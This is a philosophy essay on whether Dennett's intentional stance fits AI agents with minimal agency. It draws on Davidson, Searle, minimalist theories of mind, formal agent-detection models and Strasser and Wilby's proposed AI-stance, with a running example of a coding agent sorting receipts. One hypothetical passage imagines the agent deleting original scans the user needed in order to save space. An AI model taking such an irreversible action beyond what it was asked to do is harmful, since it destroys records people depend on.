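# Can the intentional stance explain interactions between people and AI systems with minimal agency?

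## Explaining behaviour by belief and desire, and what counts as minimal agency

The intentional stance is a way of predicting or explaining a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the idea in 1971, using a chess-playing computer as his example. Computers now take part in activities that look more cooperative than a chess match, and philosophers disagree about whether the stance suits computers in these activities.

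Suppose a programmer and an AI agent are writing a small program to sort scanned receipts by month. An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a language model with tools attached, that pursues a task over many steps. The programmer describes the job and writes a few tests. The agent drafts the code and runs the tests, and one fails because the program put a receipt dated 03/04 in March instead of April. The agent changes the function that reads dates so that it reads the day first, runs the tests again, and asks whether any of the receipts come from the United States. What explains the edit and the question?

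Most people would answer as they would about a human colleague. The agent believed that these receipts put the day first and wanted the tests to pass, so it changed the order. This belief/desire explanation cites two propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. Here they are the belief *that* the day comes first and the desire *that* the tests pass. Hoping or fearing that something is so is also a propositional attitude. A true report of such an attitude can become false when one description of a thing is replaced with another description of the same thing. Suppose the failing test is also the test that the programmer wrote last. Someone can believe that the failing test concerns dates without believing that the programmer's latest test does. Philosophers call vocabulary that behaves like this "intentional", and the intentional stance takes its name from this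 use. In everyday speech the word has a different, narrower sense, "done on purpose".

### Three ways to predict the agent

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one predicts behaviour from the system's physical state and the laws of nature. For the coding agent, this would mean following electrical states through the chips of a data centre. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but pointless, even for the far smaller machines he had in mind. The physical stance is useful mostly when something breaks, as when one predicts that the agent won't answer because its server has no power.

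Taking the design stance means predicting a system's behaviour from what its makers designed it to do, assuming that it functions as designed. Someone who knows that the agent's makers set it to rerun all tests after every edit can predict the next test run without considering the agent's beliefs. In the present case, such knowledge supports only limited predictions, because nobody wrote a rule about receipts into the language model.

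The intentional stance adds the assumption that the system is rational. One works out the most reasonable action given the system's goals, constraints and information, and predicts that the system will take it. Here the goal is to make the tests pass, a constraint might be that the programmer has forbidden changes to the tests, and the information includes the error message. The information can also be false. If the project notes wrongly stated that every receipt was American, one would predict that the agent leaves the month first and looks for the fault elsewhere.

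Dennett called a system intentional if one can predict or explain its behaviour in this way. By his definition, a thing is an intentional system only relative to somebody's strategy for predicting it, and he regarded the choice of strategy as practical. A player facing the chess computer takes the intentional stance, an engineer redesigning it takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance. The same person can move between these stances without contradiction.

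### Action and mere behaviour

Strasser and Wilby, two philosophers who think the stance is a poor fit for partners like the coding agent, start from an older distinction. Philosophers commonly separate actions, such as closing a window, from mere behaviour, such as a sneeze, which only happens in or through someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes what it calls the standard conception, on which an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Suppose you turn on the light and, without meaning to, alert a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the same event was intentional as a turning-on of the light. The standard theory adds that beliefs, desires or intentions that make sense of the event must have caused it in the right way.

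By this measure, the agent's edit is an action only if beliefs and desires cause it. Otherwise it is mere behaviour, however clever. Strasser and Wilby point out in *The AI-Stance* that those who assume machines cannot act intentionally must then describe every interaction with a machine as tool use. A hybrid interaction, one between a person and an artificial system that is more than tool use, would be impossible by definition. Two well-known views reach this conclusion for quite different reasons.

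Donald Davidson, whose work laid the ground for the standard theory, held that no one can have a single attitude without having many others. On his account, to act intentionally is to act for a reason, and a reason consists of a desire and a belief that together cause the action and make sense of it. But the pair can do this only alongside other beliefs. Strasser and Wilby illustrate this with the intention to pour a cup of coffee. Someone who has that intention must understand what pouring is and that liquids can be poured. Without the belief that coffee is a liquid, the original desire and belief no longer make sense of the action. Each supporting belief needs support in turn, so anyone who has one attitude has a great many, and they mostly cohere. Davidson concluded that no creature can have just a few beliefs, and that the difference between having some attitudes and having none is therefore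 "dramatic".

The agent's supposed belief about the receipts would likewise depend on other beliefs. The agent would have to believe that a year has twelve months and that 03/04 stands for a day, and know what a receipt is. Strasser and Wilby assumed that artificial systems were too inflexible and unsystematic to meet Davidson's standard. That assumption is now dated, because a current agent will answer questions on all these points correctly and use the answers in its code. It remains open whether the answers express connected beliefs or are only connected sentences. Davidson did not rule out a thinking artefact in principle, but he required it to have most of the background beliefs that people have and a history of causal interaction with the things it thinks about. An agent that runs a test and gets the result back has at least the beginnings of such a history with programs, but it has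 no such history with things like coffee.

John Searle's objection applies no matter how much a machine can do. In a passage that Strasser and Wilby quote, he lists consciousness and intentionality among biological phenomena, alongside growth, digestion and the secretion of bile. He gives the argument behind this in a BBC radio lecture, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (Searle, 1984). A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form alone, but a mind's thoughts are about something. Since form alone does not settle what a symbol is about, Searle concludes that running a program can never be sufficient for having a mind.

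Searle illustrates this with the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits among baskets of Chinese characters and uses an English rule book to choose which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. The replies may be as good as a native speaker's, but the person still understands no Chinese. Searle thought putting the program in a robot with cameras would not help, because the pictures would reach the room as more symbols. He and Davidson therefore differ on the coding agent, whose test results give it some contact with its subject matter on Davidson's view but are only more symbols on Searle's.

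It comes naturally to say that the agent wanted the tests to pass. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) explained why people talk in a similar way about automatic doors, which they say "know" when to open. Tools extend our purposes, so we describe them as we describe ourselves, but the metaphor doesn't show that they have beliefs or desires. On this view, the programmer, not the agent, wants the tests to pass. Searle allowed that an artefact with causal powers equal to the brain's could think, but he denied that a better program brings a machine any closer to doing so.

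### Between the two: minimalism

Strasser and Wilby reject both exclusions. They answer Davidson by citing infants and animals, which seem to take part in shared activities without an adult's stock of concepts. They add that a sharp divide would require a sudden leap from no attitudes to a whole system of them, once in evolution and again in every childhood. Davidson can reply that what infants do is not intentional in his sense. The point about the leap is harder to answer, and he conceded elsewhere that thoughtfulness comes by degrees in a growing child. Their reply to Searle is weaker. They propose assuming that biology is only one way of realising agency, which does not answer his argument about symbols.

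Their positive idea comes from developmental and comparative psychology, where researchers had tended towards the same two explanations of how infants and animals deal with other minds. Either infants and animals fully grasp beliefs as beliefs, or they generalise from observed behaviour. Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, called this a false alternative, and minimalism is the attempt to describe what lies between the two.

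Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, worked out one such middle case in detail. They asked what a creature with no concept of belief could represent that would let it track others' beliefs, within limits. They compared this to how someone who has never heard of toxins can still avoid many of them by avoiding food that smells foul. Similarly, a creature might track beliefs by representing something simpler that tends to accompany them.

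Butterfill and Apperly propose a relation called registration. An individual registers an object at a place if that is where she most recently encountered it. Since the object may have moved in the meantime, a registration can be incorrect, as a belief can be false. A creature can predict many of others' mistakes by expecting them to act as if objects were where they last registered them. In one experiment they discuss, an adult saw a piece of melon go into a box and was absent when it moved to another. Looking times suggested that fifteen-month-old infants expected the adult to reach into the first box. The experimenters inferred that infants ascribe beliefs, but ascribing registrations would explain the result equally well. It could also explain why chimpanzees go after food more readily when a dominant rival did not see it moved, and why scrub-jays hide their food again if a competitor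 watched them store it.

Registration is a relation to an object and a place, so it is not a propositional attitude. People often have beliefs about things that never existed, but nobody can register such things. Butterfill and Apperly present their account as a hypothesis to test, and do not claim that infants or scrub-jays represent registrations.

They also needed a notion of goal that did not presuppose intentions. On their definition, an outcome is the goal of a movement if movements of that type brought it about in the past and this one occurs partly for that reason. They do not offer this as a complete account of goals, and they had bodily movements in mind, but it fits AI agents surprisingly well if edits stand in for movements. Suppose developers trained a model by rewarding edits that made tests pass, and the model now produces such an edit partly because of that training. Passing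 the tests is then the goal of the edit in this thin sense, whether or not the model has desires.

Other minimalists apply the approach to joint action. Strasser and Wilby name Elisabeth Pacherie, for her work on an undemanding form of shared intention, and John Michael and colleagues, for their work on the sense of commitment. They all claim that some of what joint agency presupposes requires only representational states, which need not belong to a richly connected system of attitudes. Fiebich, in *Minimal Cooperation and Shared Agency*, describes a thought experiment by Butterfill and Pacherie about creatures whose social skills are limited to tracking one another's goals but who can still move a boulder together. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, gives a methodological reason for starting with such simple cases, namely that philosophers who begin with human intentional action find it difficult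 to say anything positive about more elementary kinds.

Minimal agency, then, is a capacity to act that goes beyond mere behaviour but lacks the rich, connected set of attitudes of an adult human. Typical adults have full-fledged agency, which means that they also weigh and choose ends and that others can hold them responsible. Strasser and Wilby ascribe minimal agency to some artificial systems because they act with some autonomy, learn from experience and react to social cues. They draw only indirect support from psychology. Butterfill and Apperly's construction concerns how a creature might track other minds, and it does not show that what the creature itself does counts as action without a web of attitudes. It does make the middle ground defensible by showing how a state can represent something, be right or wrong, and guide behaviour without being a belief in Davidson's sense.

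Barandiaran and colleagues, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, also use the term "minimal agency", but their definition excludes AI systems, unlike Strasser and Wilby's. It requires an agent to maintain itself through metabolism but not to have mental representations, so bacteria qualify. From here on, this report uses the term in Strasser and Wilby's sense.

### What it would be to explain the agent's part

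Dennett's definition mentions explaining and predicting together, and the debate about AI partners adds two further issues. These need to be separated because one can accept the intentional stance in one respect and reject it in another.

One issue is whether the intentional stance predicts behaviour accurately. The programmer expects the agent to open the date function next, and we can check whether it does. Searle's argument has no bearing on this. He even grants that someone outside the Chinese room who treats it as a speaker of Chinese will get the replies they expect.

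At least for those who follow Davidson, the intentional stance can predict an action without explaining it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* entry, he held that reasons explain actions just insofar as they cause them. People often have several good reasons for what they do but act on only one, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* entry notes, and that reason is the one that causes the action. Suppose training had disposed the agent to edit whichever function an error message mentions. It would have made the same edit, and an account of its beliefs and desires would have predicted that edit correctly but misidentified the cause. An error message that mentioned the wrong function would show whether the agent was acting on this disposition or on those beliefs and desires.

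A further question is whether the attributions are true, such as whether the agent believes anything about receipts. Dennett set this question aside in 1971. His definition requires only that ascribing beliefs works, and calling the things ascribed "belief-analogues" instead of beliefs makes no difference to the predictions. Interpretationists go further and hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them, on the assumption that it is rational, predicts its behaviour well enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the standard theory are realists of some kind, who also require internal states with the right contents.

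Last, a stance may or may not be appropriate towards a partner in an interaction. Strasser and Wilby distinguish an observer's stance towards a system in general from the stance someone takes towards it while doing something with it, and they restrict their proposal to the second. If the agent deletes half the receipts, a programmer who has been explaining its work by what it believes and wants may start to blame it. Some commentators think that anything that acts intentionally is potentially responsible, but Dennett does not. He meant the intentional stance to apply whether or not a machine counts as a moral agent, and Strasser and Wilby acknowledge that he reserved another stance for ethical matters. They worry about what people too easily associate with the intentional stance and about what it presupposes in a partner.

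They argue that a full intentional stance towards an AI partner would have to wait for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that until then such partners call for a stance of their own. Dennett required much less, only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system help predict its behaviour. The disputed question is whether predictive usefulness is enough when the system is a partner with minimal agency, or whether explaining its part in the interaction by belief and desire credits it with a kind of agency it lacks.

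## The chess-playing computer and the case from successful prediction

### How an opponent predicts the machine

Dennett's argument begins with someone who is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. A person who knew the program exactly could derive the move from the design stance by working through the program's instructions. They might do this at the level of transistors and switches, or at the level of larger parts that generate strategies and test their consequences. But Dennett observed that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way. Prediction from the physical stance is even less feasible, so neither stance helps a player during a game.

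The player can instead work out the best move and expect the computer to make it. This assumes that the machine works as designed, which the design stance also assumes, and that the design is optimal, so the computer will choose the most rational move. "Rational" here means only well designed for reaching certain goals under certain constraints. In chess, the goals include checkmate, winning pieces and defence, and the constraints are the rules and the starting position. The player then asks which move is most rational given these goals and constraints and the information the computer has.

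The computer may have information about its opponent as well as the position of the pieces. If it has information that the opponent cannot see four moves ahead and is too fond of exchanging knights for bishops, the most rational move might be a trap that would fail against a better player.

By now the player has ascribed goals and information to the machine. Dennett says it is "a small step" to calling the information its beliefs and the goals its desires. The step is small because possessing information, in the sense that matters here, is already much like believing. A man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he can't read possesses its contents in a way, but they don't affect what he does. The computer must possess its information in a stronger sense, since it uses the information to choose a move. Anyone who objects to the word "belief" should therefore have objected earlier, when the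 player asked what information the computer had, and Searle would have objected then.

Dennett put several limits on the argument. Since the choice of stance is practical, a player facing the machine is free to refuse the intentional stance and "accept its checkmates". The method works whether or not the machine is conscious. He also did not offer the chess computer as an adequate model of a mind. He called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because, unlike any person or animal, it does nothing but play chess. Chess is also an unusually easy case, because the rules fix the goal and both sides can see the whole board. A programmer working with the coding agent, by contrast, has to find out which files it has read and how it has interpreted the task.

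Dennett was also careful about what such predictions explain. If someone asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, he would bet that more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The bet relies on their being able to get the answer right and wanting to, but not on any view of how their brains do arithmetic, so winning it would not support one. Dennett compares intentional explanation to taking out a loan. A theorist who describes messages inside a system assumes something intelligent enough to read them, and must eventually repay the loan by describing mechanisms that do the same job without any intelligence of their own. "It moved the queen because it saw the threat" explains the move to an opponent, but it takes for granted the ability to see threats and respond sensibly, which is what a psychologist or a programmer would want explained.

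In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) describe the choice among stances as a trade-off between efficiency and accuracy. People move from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, because each gives quicker predictions, and they move back when those predictions turn out wrong. They also point out an ambiguity in the chess example. Knowing how a computer "is designed" may mean knowing what its parts do or knowing what the programmers meant them to do. Knowing what the programmers meant already involves taking the intentional stance towards them. A player who thinks "they will have made it protect its king" is relying on the programmers' beliefs and desires, which doesn't commit her to any view about the machine's own.

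### From useful prediction to true belief

In 1971 Dennett treated the question of whether the computer really has beliefs as beside the point, but ten years later it had become central. In *True Believers* (1981), a lecture reprinted in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, he argued that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, having a belief means being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

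The lecture also gives rules for finding the interpretation. The interpreter first attributes the beliefs the system ought to have, which are all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. The interpreter then adds the desires it ought to have. For people, these begin with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and extend to whatever they believe to be the best means to these. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how it arose, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

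Such rules could turn everything into a believer. Dennett raises this objection himself, using the lectern in front of him as an example. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we would predict that it stays put, and it does. Dennett rejects this case because the prediction is worthless. We already knew that the lectern would not move, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, the strategy gives predictions that we could not otherwise get.

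A thermostat is harder to dismiss because it reacts to its surroundings. One might credit it with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Dennett accepts this, but adds that such states are barely about temperature, because the same device, wired to other equipment, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. The thermostat could be given further abilities, such as recognising when people are shivering, using geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buying its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, its internal organisation would suit fewer other jobs, and its states would become more definitely about heat and about this room. Dennett finds no point at which real representation begins, so his account removes the dramatic difference Davidson sees between having some attitudes and having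 none.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter requirement, a "unity condition" that works as a rule of parsimony. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many kinds of sensory input, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly these cases. We can explain them all by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide food. With a thermostat, one simple mechanism already covers every occasion on which we might say that it wanted the room warmer, so talk of belief and desire adds nothing to the explanation.

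How this rule applies to a chess program depends on what counts as a mechanism. The program's replies to different threats may look nothing alike on the board, which is a reason to group them by a desire to win. But if the program finds them all by the same search through possible continuations, they can be grouped by that search too.

Another worry is that this makes belief depend on the observer. Engineers don't need the intentional stance to deal with thermostats, and sufficiently clever Martians wouldn't need it to deal with us, so it might seem that we have no beliefs from their point of view. Dennett replies that people may choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact. He imagines a prediction contest in which a human and a Martian watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks the caller whether he is really bringing the boss home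 to dinner within the hour, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating the path of every particle involved. Without the concepts of belief and desire, the Martian would find the human's success miraculous. It would have missed the real pattern that many different movements of cars and vocal cords would have led to the same dinner.

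In recent work on AI, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a frame of reference. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett's position allows for much of this. He grants that what we ascribe depends on our interests and models, and insists only that the person who chooses a model does not decide how well it predicts.

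### A threatened checkmate

A short chess opening shows how much the strategy can predict. The computer is playing Black, and the game begins 1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Nc6 3.Qh5. White's queen and bishop now both attack the pawn on f7, next to Black's king, and White threatens checkmate by taking it with the queen. The task is to predict the computer's next move.

Black has 28 legal moves, and 20 of them allow checkmate at once. Of the remaining eight, ...Qg5 and ...Qh4 lose the queen, ...Ke7 exposes the king, ...d5 gives up a pawn, and ...Nh6 defends f7 with a knight that White's other bishop can soon attack. That leaves ...g6, which blocks the path of White's queen, and ...Qe7 and ...Qf6, which defend the pawn on f7. The position fits Dennett's remark that a typical chess position offers very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with anything to be said for them.

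Suppose one observer thinks the computer moves at random and gives each of the 28 legal moves a probability of 1/28. Another thinks it moves rationally and gives each of the three good replies a probability of 1/3. If the computer plays ...g6, one of the good replies, that move was 28/3 times as probable under the rational hypothesis as under the random one, so the evidence favours the rational hypothesis by about 9 to 1. A good reply in a second, independent position of the same kind would raise the ratio to about 87 to 1.

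The rational hypothesis in this form is too rigid, however, because a single ...Nh6 would refute it. A more careful observer might put 90 per cent on the three good moves and spread the other 10 per cent evenly over the remaining 25. Each good move then has a probability of 0.30, and each of the others has 0.004. A good reply now favours rationality by 8.4 to 1, and any other reply favours randomness by about 9 to 1.

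However, predicting the program's moves better than random choice does shows only that the moves have something to do with the position. Someone who denies that the program has beliefs can accept all of these odds. The rational hypothesis should instead be compared with a description of a mechanism that produces good moves, with no mention of goals. For example, many chess programs contain a list of standard replies to common openings. If the list contains this position with the reply ...g6, it gives that move a probability of 1 and is favored over the rational hypothesis by 3 to 1. But the list predicts nothing for positions it doesn't contain, and a list for the whole of chess would be impossibly long. A fair comparison has to weigh how well each description predicts against how much information it must contain.

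### Formal versions of the comparison

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out a comparison of this kind. They describe the same system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that goes from its past inputs and outputs to probabilities for its next output. As an agent, it has a goal and takes the best action towards it, except for a small chance at each step of doing something else. Many rules and many goals are possible, so they take a weighted average over each set. In the most general version, every extra bit needed to state a rule halves its weight, so an enormous list of chess replies would start at an enormous disadvantage. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

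P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the average for the device descriptions.

The scheme gives sensible results in familiar cases. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path, so physics does better. A thermostat is on a "knife edge" because the mechanical description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the goal-based one, "keep the temperature close to the setting". Orseau and colleagues also consider the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game go. The network plays at a high level by reacting to the position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, which makes it far longer than "it wants to win".

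They tested the idea on a triangle that they could steer around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description could use only the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it, which still allows more than 100 trillion rules. An agent description could use only four goals, one for each balloon. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
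|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Followed the walls | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | Agent, if goals may change | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

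The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" explains the wall-following triangle's movement better than saying that it wants to avoid walls. The roundabout route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because the balloon is so hard to reach that even an inefficient path there is unlikely without the goal of reaching it. The triangle that changes goals shows how much the verdict depends on which kinds of agent the observer has considered. If agents must keep one goal throughout, the odds favor the device description by about a trillion to 1.

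Both descriptions do badly in the random case. Guessing each of the four directions with equal probability at every step would have beaten even the device description by about 20 to 1. Random guessing is therefore a useful minimum standard, because a description that can't beat it captures no real pattern.

The experiment leaves out much of what makes the intentional stance interesting. The goals were few and hand-picked. The agents had an accurate map, so no prediction depended on a false belief. Orseau and colleagues also say that their devices represent the physical stance and that they ignore the design stance. But a rule for reacting to walls involves no physics and looks more like a simple design.

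A deeper problem is that a program for working out the best way to reach a goal is itself a device. If we penalize descriptions only for length, the device description can always include such a program, so the agent description can be better by no more than a fixed margin. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing device descriptions for computing time as well. But the agent description has no penalty for planning, so everything may then look like an agent, and they propose a heavier penalty on goals to compensate. The chess program raised the same difficulty for Bennett's rule. A program that searches for winning moves fits both descriptions, because the shortest account of its design already includes what it is searching for.

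McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask a more basic question in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, which is what combinations of goal and belief are consistent with a system's behaviour at all. They assume an observer knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs. A goal is an event, and the system acts to maximise the probability that the event happens at least once. The system's beliefs describe an environment in which its behaviour would maximise that probability, though the real environment may be quite different.

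Their main result is that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For any deterministic system there is even an interpretation on which its behaviour is the only optimal one. As with the lectern, we can construct it by choosing beliefs to fit the behaviour, in this case that the system will lose all chance of success if it does anything else. The existence of a fitting set of beliefs and desires therefore cannot distinguish agents from other systems, and McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for attempts like *Agents and Devices* to detect agents by their behaviour. They acknowledge that their framework does not yet determine which interpretations are better, and suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real systems can compute and remember.

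They also prove that one can always update the ascribed beliefs by Bayes' rule when new information arrives, provided that one also takes the system to assume that it has not yet succeeded. If one success is all that counts, nothing the system does after succeeding matters, so it may as well act as if it had not. The result fails for some systems with limited memory.

The formal work therefore supports part of Dennett's reply about the lectern. Beliefs and goals that fit a system's behaviour are easy to find, so ascribing them is justified only if the ascription is simpler than the behaviour it predicts. Researchers have not settled how to measure that simplicity. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the intentional stance increasingly useful for describing and predicting AI agents, but asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough for researchers to measure them. The philosopher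 Keith Frankish has extended the chess case to chatbots, and researchers have begun to test such ascriptions on language models.

### Stronger players and irrational believers

The chess argument has a weakness that has grown as chess programs have improved. To predict the most rational move, a person has to find it, and Dennett foresaw that a player might not be as good at this as the computer. Today the best programs beat every human player, so a person facing one in a complicated position can predict that it will win but often not which move it will make. The assumption of optimal design is safer than ever, but it helps less in predicting individual moves than it did when programs were weak. The person could ask a second program for the best move, which would keep the form of an intentional prediction but leave the reasoning to a machine.

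In 1981 Dennett treated the lack of detail in these predictions as a strength. Nobody can predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but one may be very confident that the trader won't buy shares in utilities today. Likewise, one can predict that a strong chess program won't give its queen away for nothing. How useful such predictions are depends on what one is doing with the machine. Knowing that she will lose is of little use to the program's opponent. The programmer with the receipts rarely needs to predict the exact edit, and would be content to know that the tests will pass and that the agent won't change the tests.

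The philosopher Stephen Stich raised the opposite difficulty, that real believers are often less rational than the theory requires. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), an essay from the early 1980s that he later reprinted, describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives Stich two cents too little in change. Stich concludes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. In another example, an astronaut sees an asteroid through the window but forgets to allow for its gravity when setting the controls. Everyone understands such explanations, but an ideally rational system draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, so it could not have made either mistake. Desires raise the same problem, since a man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives may still want the chocolate bar at the checkout and eat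 it.

Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. On the "hard line", intentional description stops applying where rationality ends. When a prediction fails, we first revise our view of what the person knows or wants. If predictions keep failing, we eventually drop the assumption of rationality and predict from the design stance. Stich answers that we can coherently describe a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. Dennett also appeals to evolution, which he expects to have produced creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. But an animal that avoids everything resembling a food that once made it ill may have many false beliefs about what is poisonous and still do very well.

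The "soft line" is more plausible. *True Believers* starts from perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require. Elsewhere, in a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett grants that people learn from experience how others tend to go wrong and use this to predict them, but he insists that this knowledge only supplements a framework of what it would be rational to believe and do. On this line, a customer can expect the boy to get the change slightly wrong.

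This deals with the lemonade stand, but the prediction now depends more on knowing how this particular system fails and less on assuming that it is rational. The formal models do not yet include such knowledge. The agents in *Agents and Devices* make mistakes by picking at random among the inferior actions, while a child learning arithmetic makes some mistakes much more often than others.

Stich would drop the ideal altogether. On his account, we understand others by comparing them with ourselves, so we can easily describe mistakes we know we make but have trouble describing those we cannot imagine making. Suppose the coding agent repairs the date function flawlessly and then reports that a folder of twelve receipts contains forty. On Dennett's soft line, we would lower our estimate of its ability to count and continue ascribing beliefs to it. On Stich's view, a few more failures as alien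 as this would leave us unsure what beliefs to ascribe to it at all, even if we had learned to predict the failures.

Stich also objects to the claim that predictability makes a true believer. He quotes Dennett's concession that some discoveries would upset our view of certain people as believers and moral agents, for instance that they were organic puppets under the remote control of Martians. Yet the puppets would be as predictable from the intentional stance as before. If the discovery would still change our minds, we must mean more by belief than predictability. Stich thinks we also take beliefs to be states inside a person that help cause what the person does. A defender of Dennett could answer that the beliefs are real but belong to the Martian operators, or to operator and puppet together. But we would need to know where the behaviour comes from to say whose beliefs they are, and we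 cannot learn that from successful prediction.

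## The case that AI partners need a stance of their own

Someone who plays against a machine or watches one work needs only to predict it well. Strasser and Wilby consider someone who does something together with a machine and must decide what to leave to it and what to check. They argue that none of Dennett's three stances suits this person, and they propose a fourth, the AI-stance.

### When a machine is more than a tool

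The argument applies only to hybrid interactions, not to tool use. Strasser (2021), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, distinguishes the two by how much control each side has. A vehicle wholly under its driver's control is a tool. At the other extreme are machines that a person can only start, where the person contributes too little for Strasser to call the interaction social. Partnership is possible with "on-the-loop" systems, in which person and machine can each step in and affect the outcome. A navigation app does not qualify, because the driver decides whether to follow its advice.

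By this test, whether the coding agent is a partner depends on its settings. An agent that must wait for approval before each edit is like the navigation app. If it edits freely while the programmer watches and sometimes redirects it, the two may be partners. If she leaves it to work overnight, they are not interacting socially, even though the agent is most independent then. Partnership in this sense is a property of the arrangement between a person and a machine, so it can't be determined by examining the machine alone.

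Strasser (2024) takes a later definition from joint work with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Under this definition, a machine can be a partner if it "rightly draws social reactions and attributions" because its features make those responses more than metaphorically apt. Searle's automatic door, which "knows" when to open, would fail this condition. Strasser also lists four ways philosophers could make room for such machines. They could widen the concept of a tool to include tools with social features, widen the concept of social interaction to include agents that are not alive, add a third category, or replace the whole division with a scale. *The AI-Stance* adds a category of explanation between the design stance and the intentional stance.

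### Why neither existing stance seems to fit

One objection to the intentional stance is that it assumes too much about the AI system. On Davidson's view of wanting, when the programmer explains an edit by saying that the agent wanted the tests to pass, she credits the agent with a large and coherent system of attitudes. Strasser and Wilby would therefore wait to apply the stance until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which in 2023 they expected to be a long way off. In its strongest form, the objection is that even a correct prediction would not justify the programmer's explanation, because the explanation would still credit the agent with a kind of mind it lacks.

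Strasser and Wilby also worry about blame. Some commentators hold that whatever acts intentionally is potentially responsible. If so, anyone who takes the intentional stance towards a machine seems to have to treat it as a full moral agent. But it makes little sense to blame even a sophisticated computer for breaking down during an important task. They conclude that the stance is a poor fit for current machines.

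A further objection is that the intentional stance works in fewer situations for machines than for people. Taking a stance involves two steps: you adopt it, and then you use its procedures to predict what the system will do. With a person, you can nearly always take the second step once you have taken the first. If you know that a friend is a sensible cook, you can also predict what the friend will do when the pan catches fire. Strasser and Wilby argue that with an artificial system, you can take the second step only within the domain its makers designed it for, because the system doesn't behave rationally outside it.

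They also reject a return to the design stance, which they say under-intellectualises such systems where the intentional stance over-intellectualises them. They argue that, within its domain, the machine follows rational patterns that a description of its design leaves out. Someone who knew only that the coding agent was built to edit files and run programs would not foresee its question about American receipts, because foreseeing it requires seeing why the question was worth asking.

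They note that Dennett once wrote that the design stance predicts a computer very accurately unless something breaks. This does not conflict with his treatment of the chess computer, because the best chess programs were already too complex for anyone to predict using that stance.

The argument concerns only the stance a partner takes during an interaction, not an observer's. Strasser and Wilby leave open whether the AI-stance would also suit other cases, such as two machines working together.

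They do not explain why the partner's position is special, but the receipts example suggests a reason. A colleague who reads the agent's log the next day only wants to understand what it did, and misjudging its abilities would lead only to a wrong prediction. The programmer has to divide the work with the agent as they go, and what she expects of it affects what she tells it. If she wrongly expects it to realise that she must keep the original scans for the tax office, she won't mention them, and the agent may delete them to save space.

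### Rational about means, silent about ends

The AI-stance rests on a distinction between two kinds of rationality. Instrumental rationality means choosing suitable means to fixed ends, while reflective rationality means choosing, comparing and reconsidering the ends themselves. Someone who takes the AI-stance treats the machine as fully rational in the instrumental sense but as having no reflective rationality. Strasser and Wilby base this on the claim that a designer or user always sets the machine's goals.

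They add that human expertise usually covers both means and ends. An architect knows how to build a house and has views about what makes it good to live in. A machine partner's expertise about means may so far exceed the person's that the person can leave the means entirely to the machine, but it is "completely silent" about ends.

Suppose the agent has sorted most of the receipts and comes to nine that are too blurred to read. Each scan has a file date, which for the legible receipts usually falls within a few days of the purchase. What should the programmer expect the agent to do?

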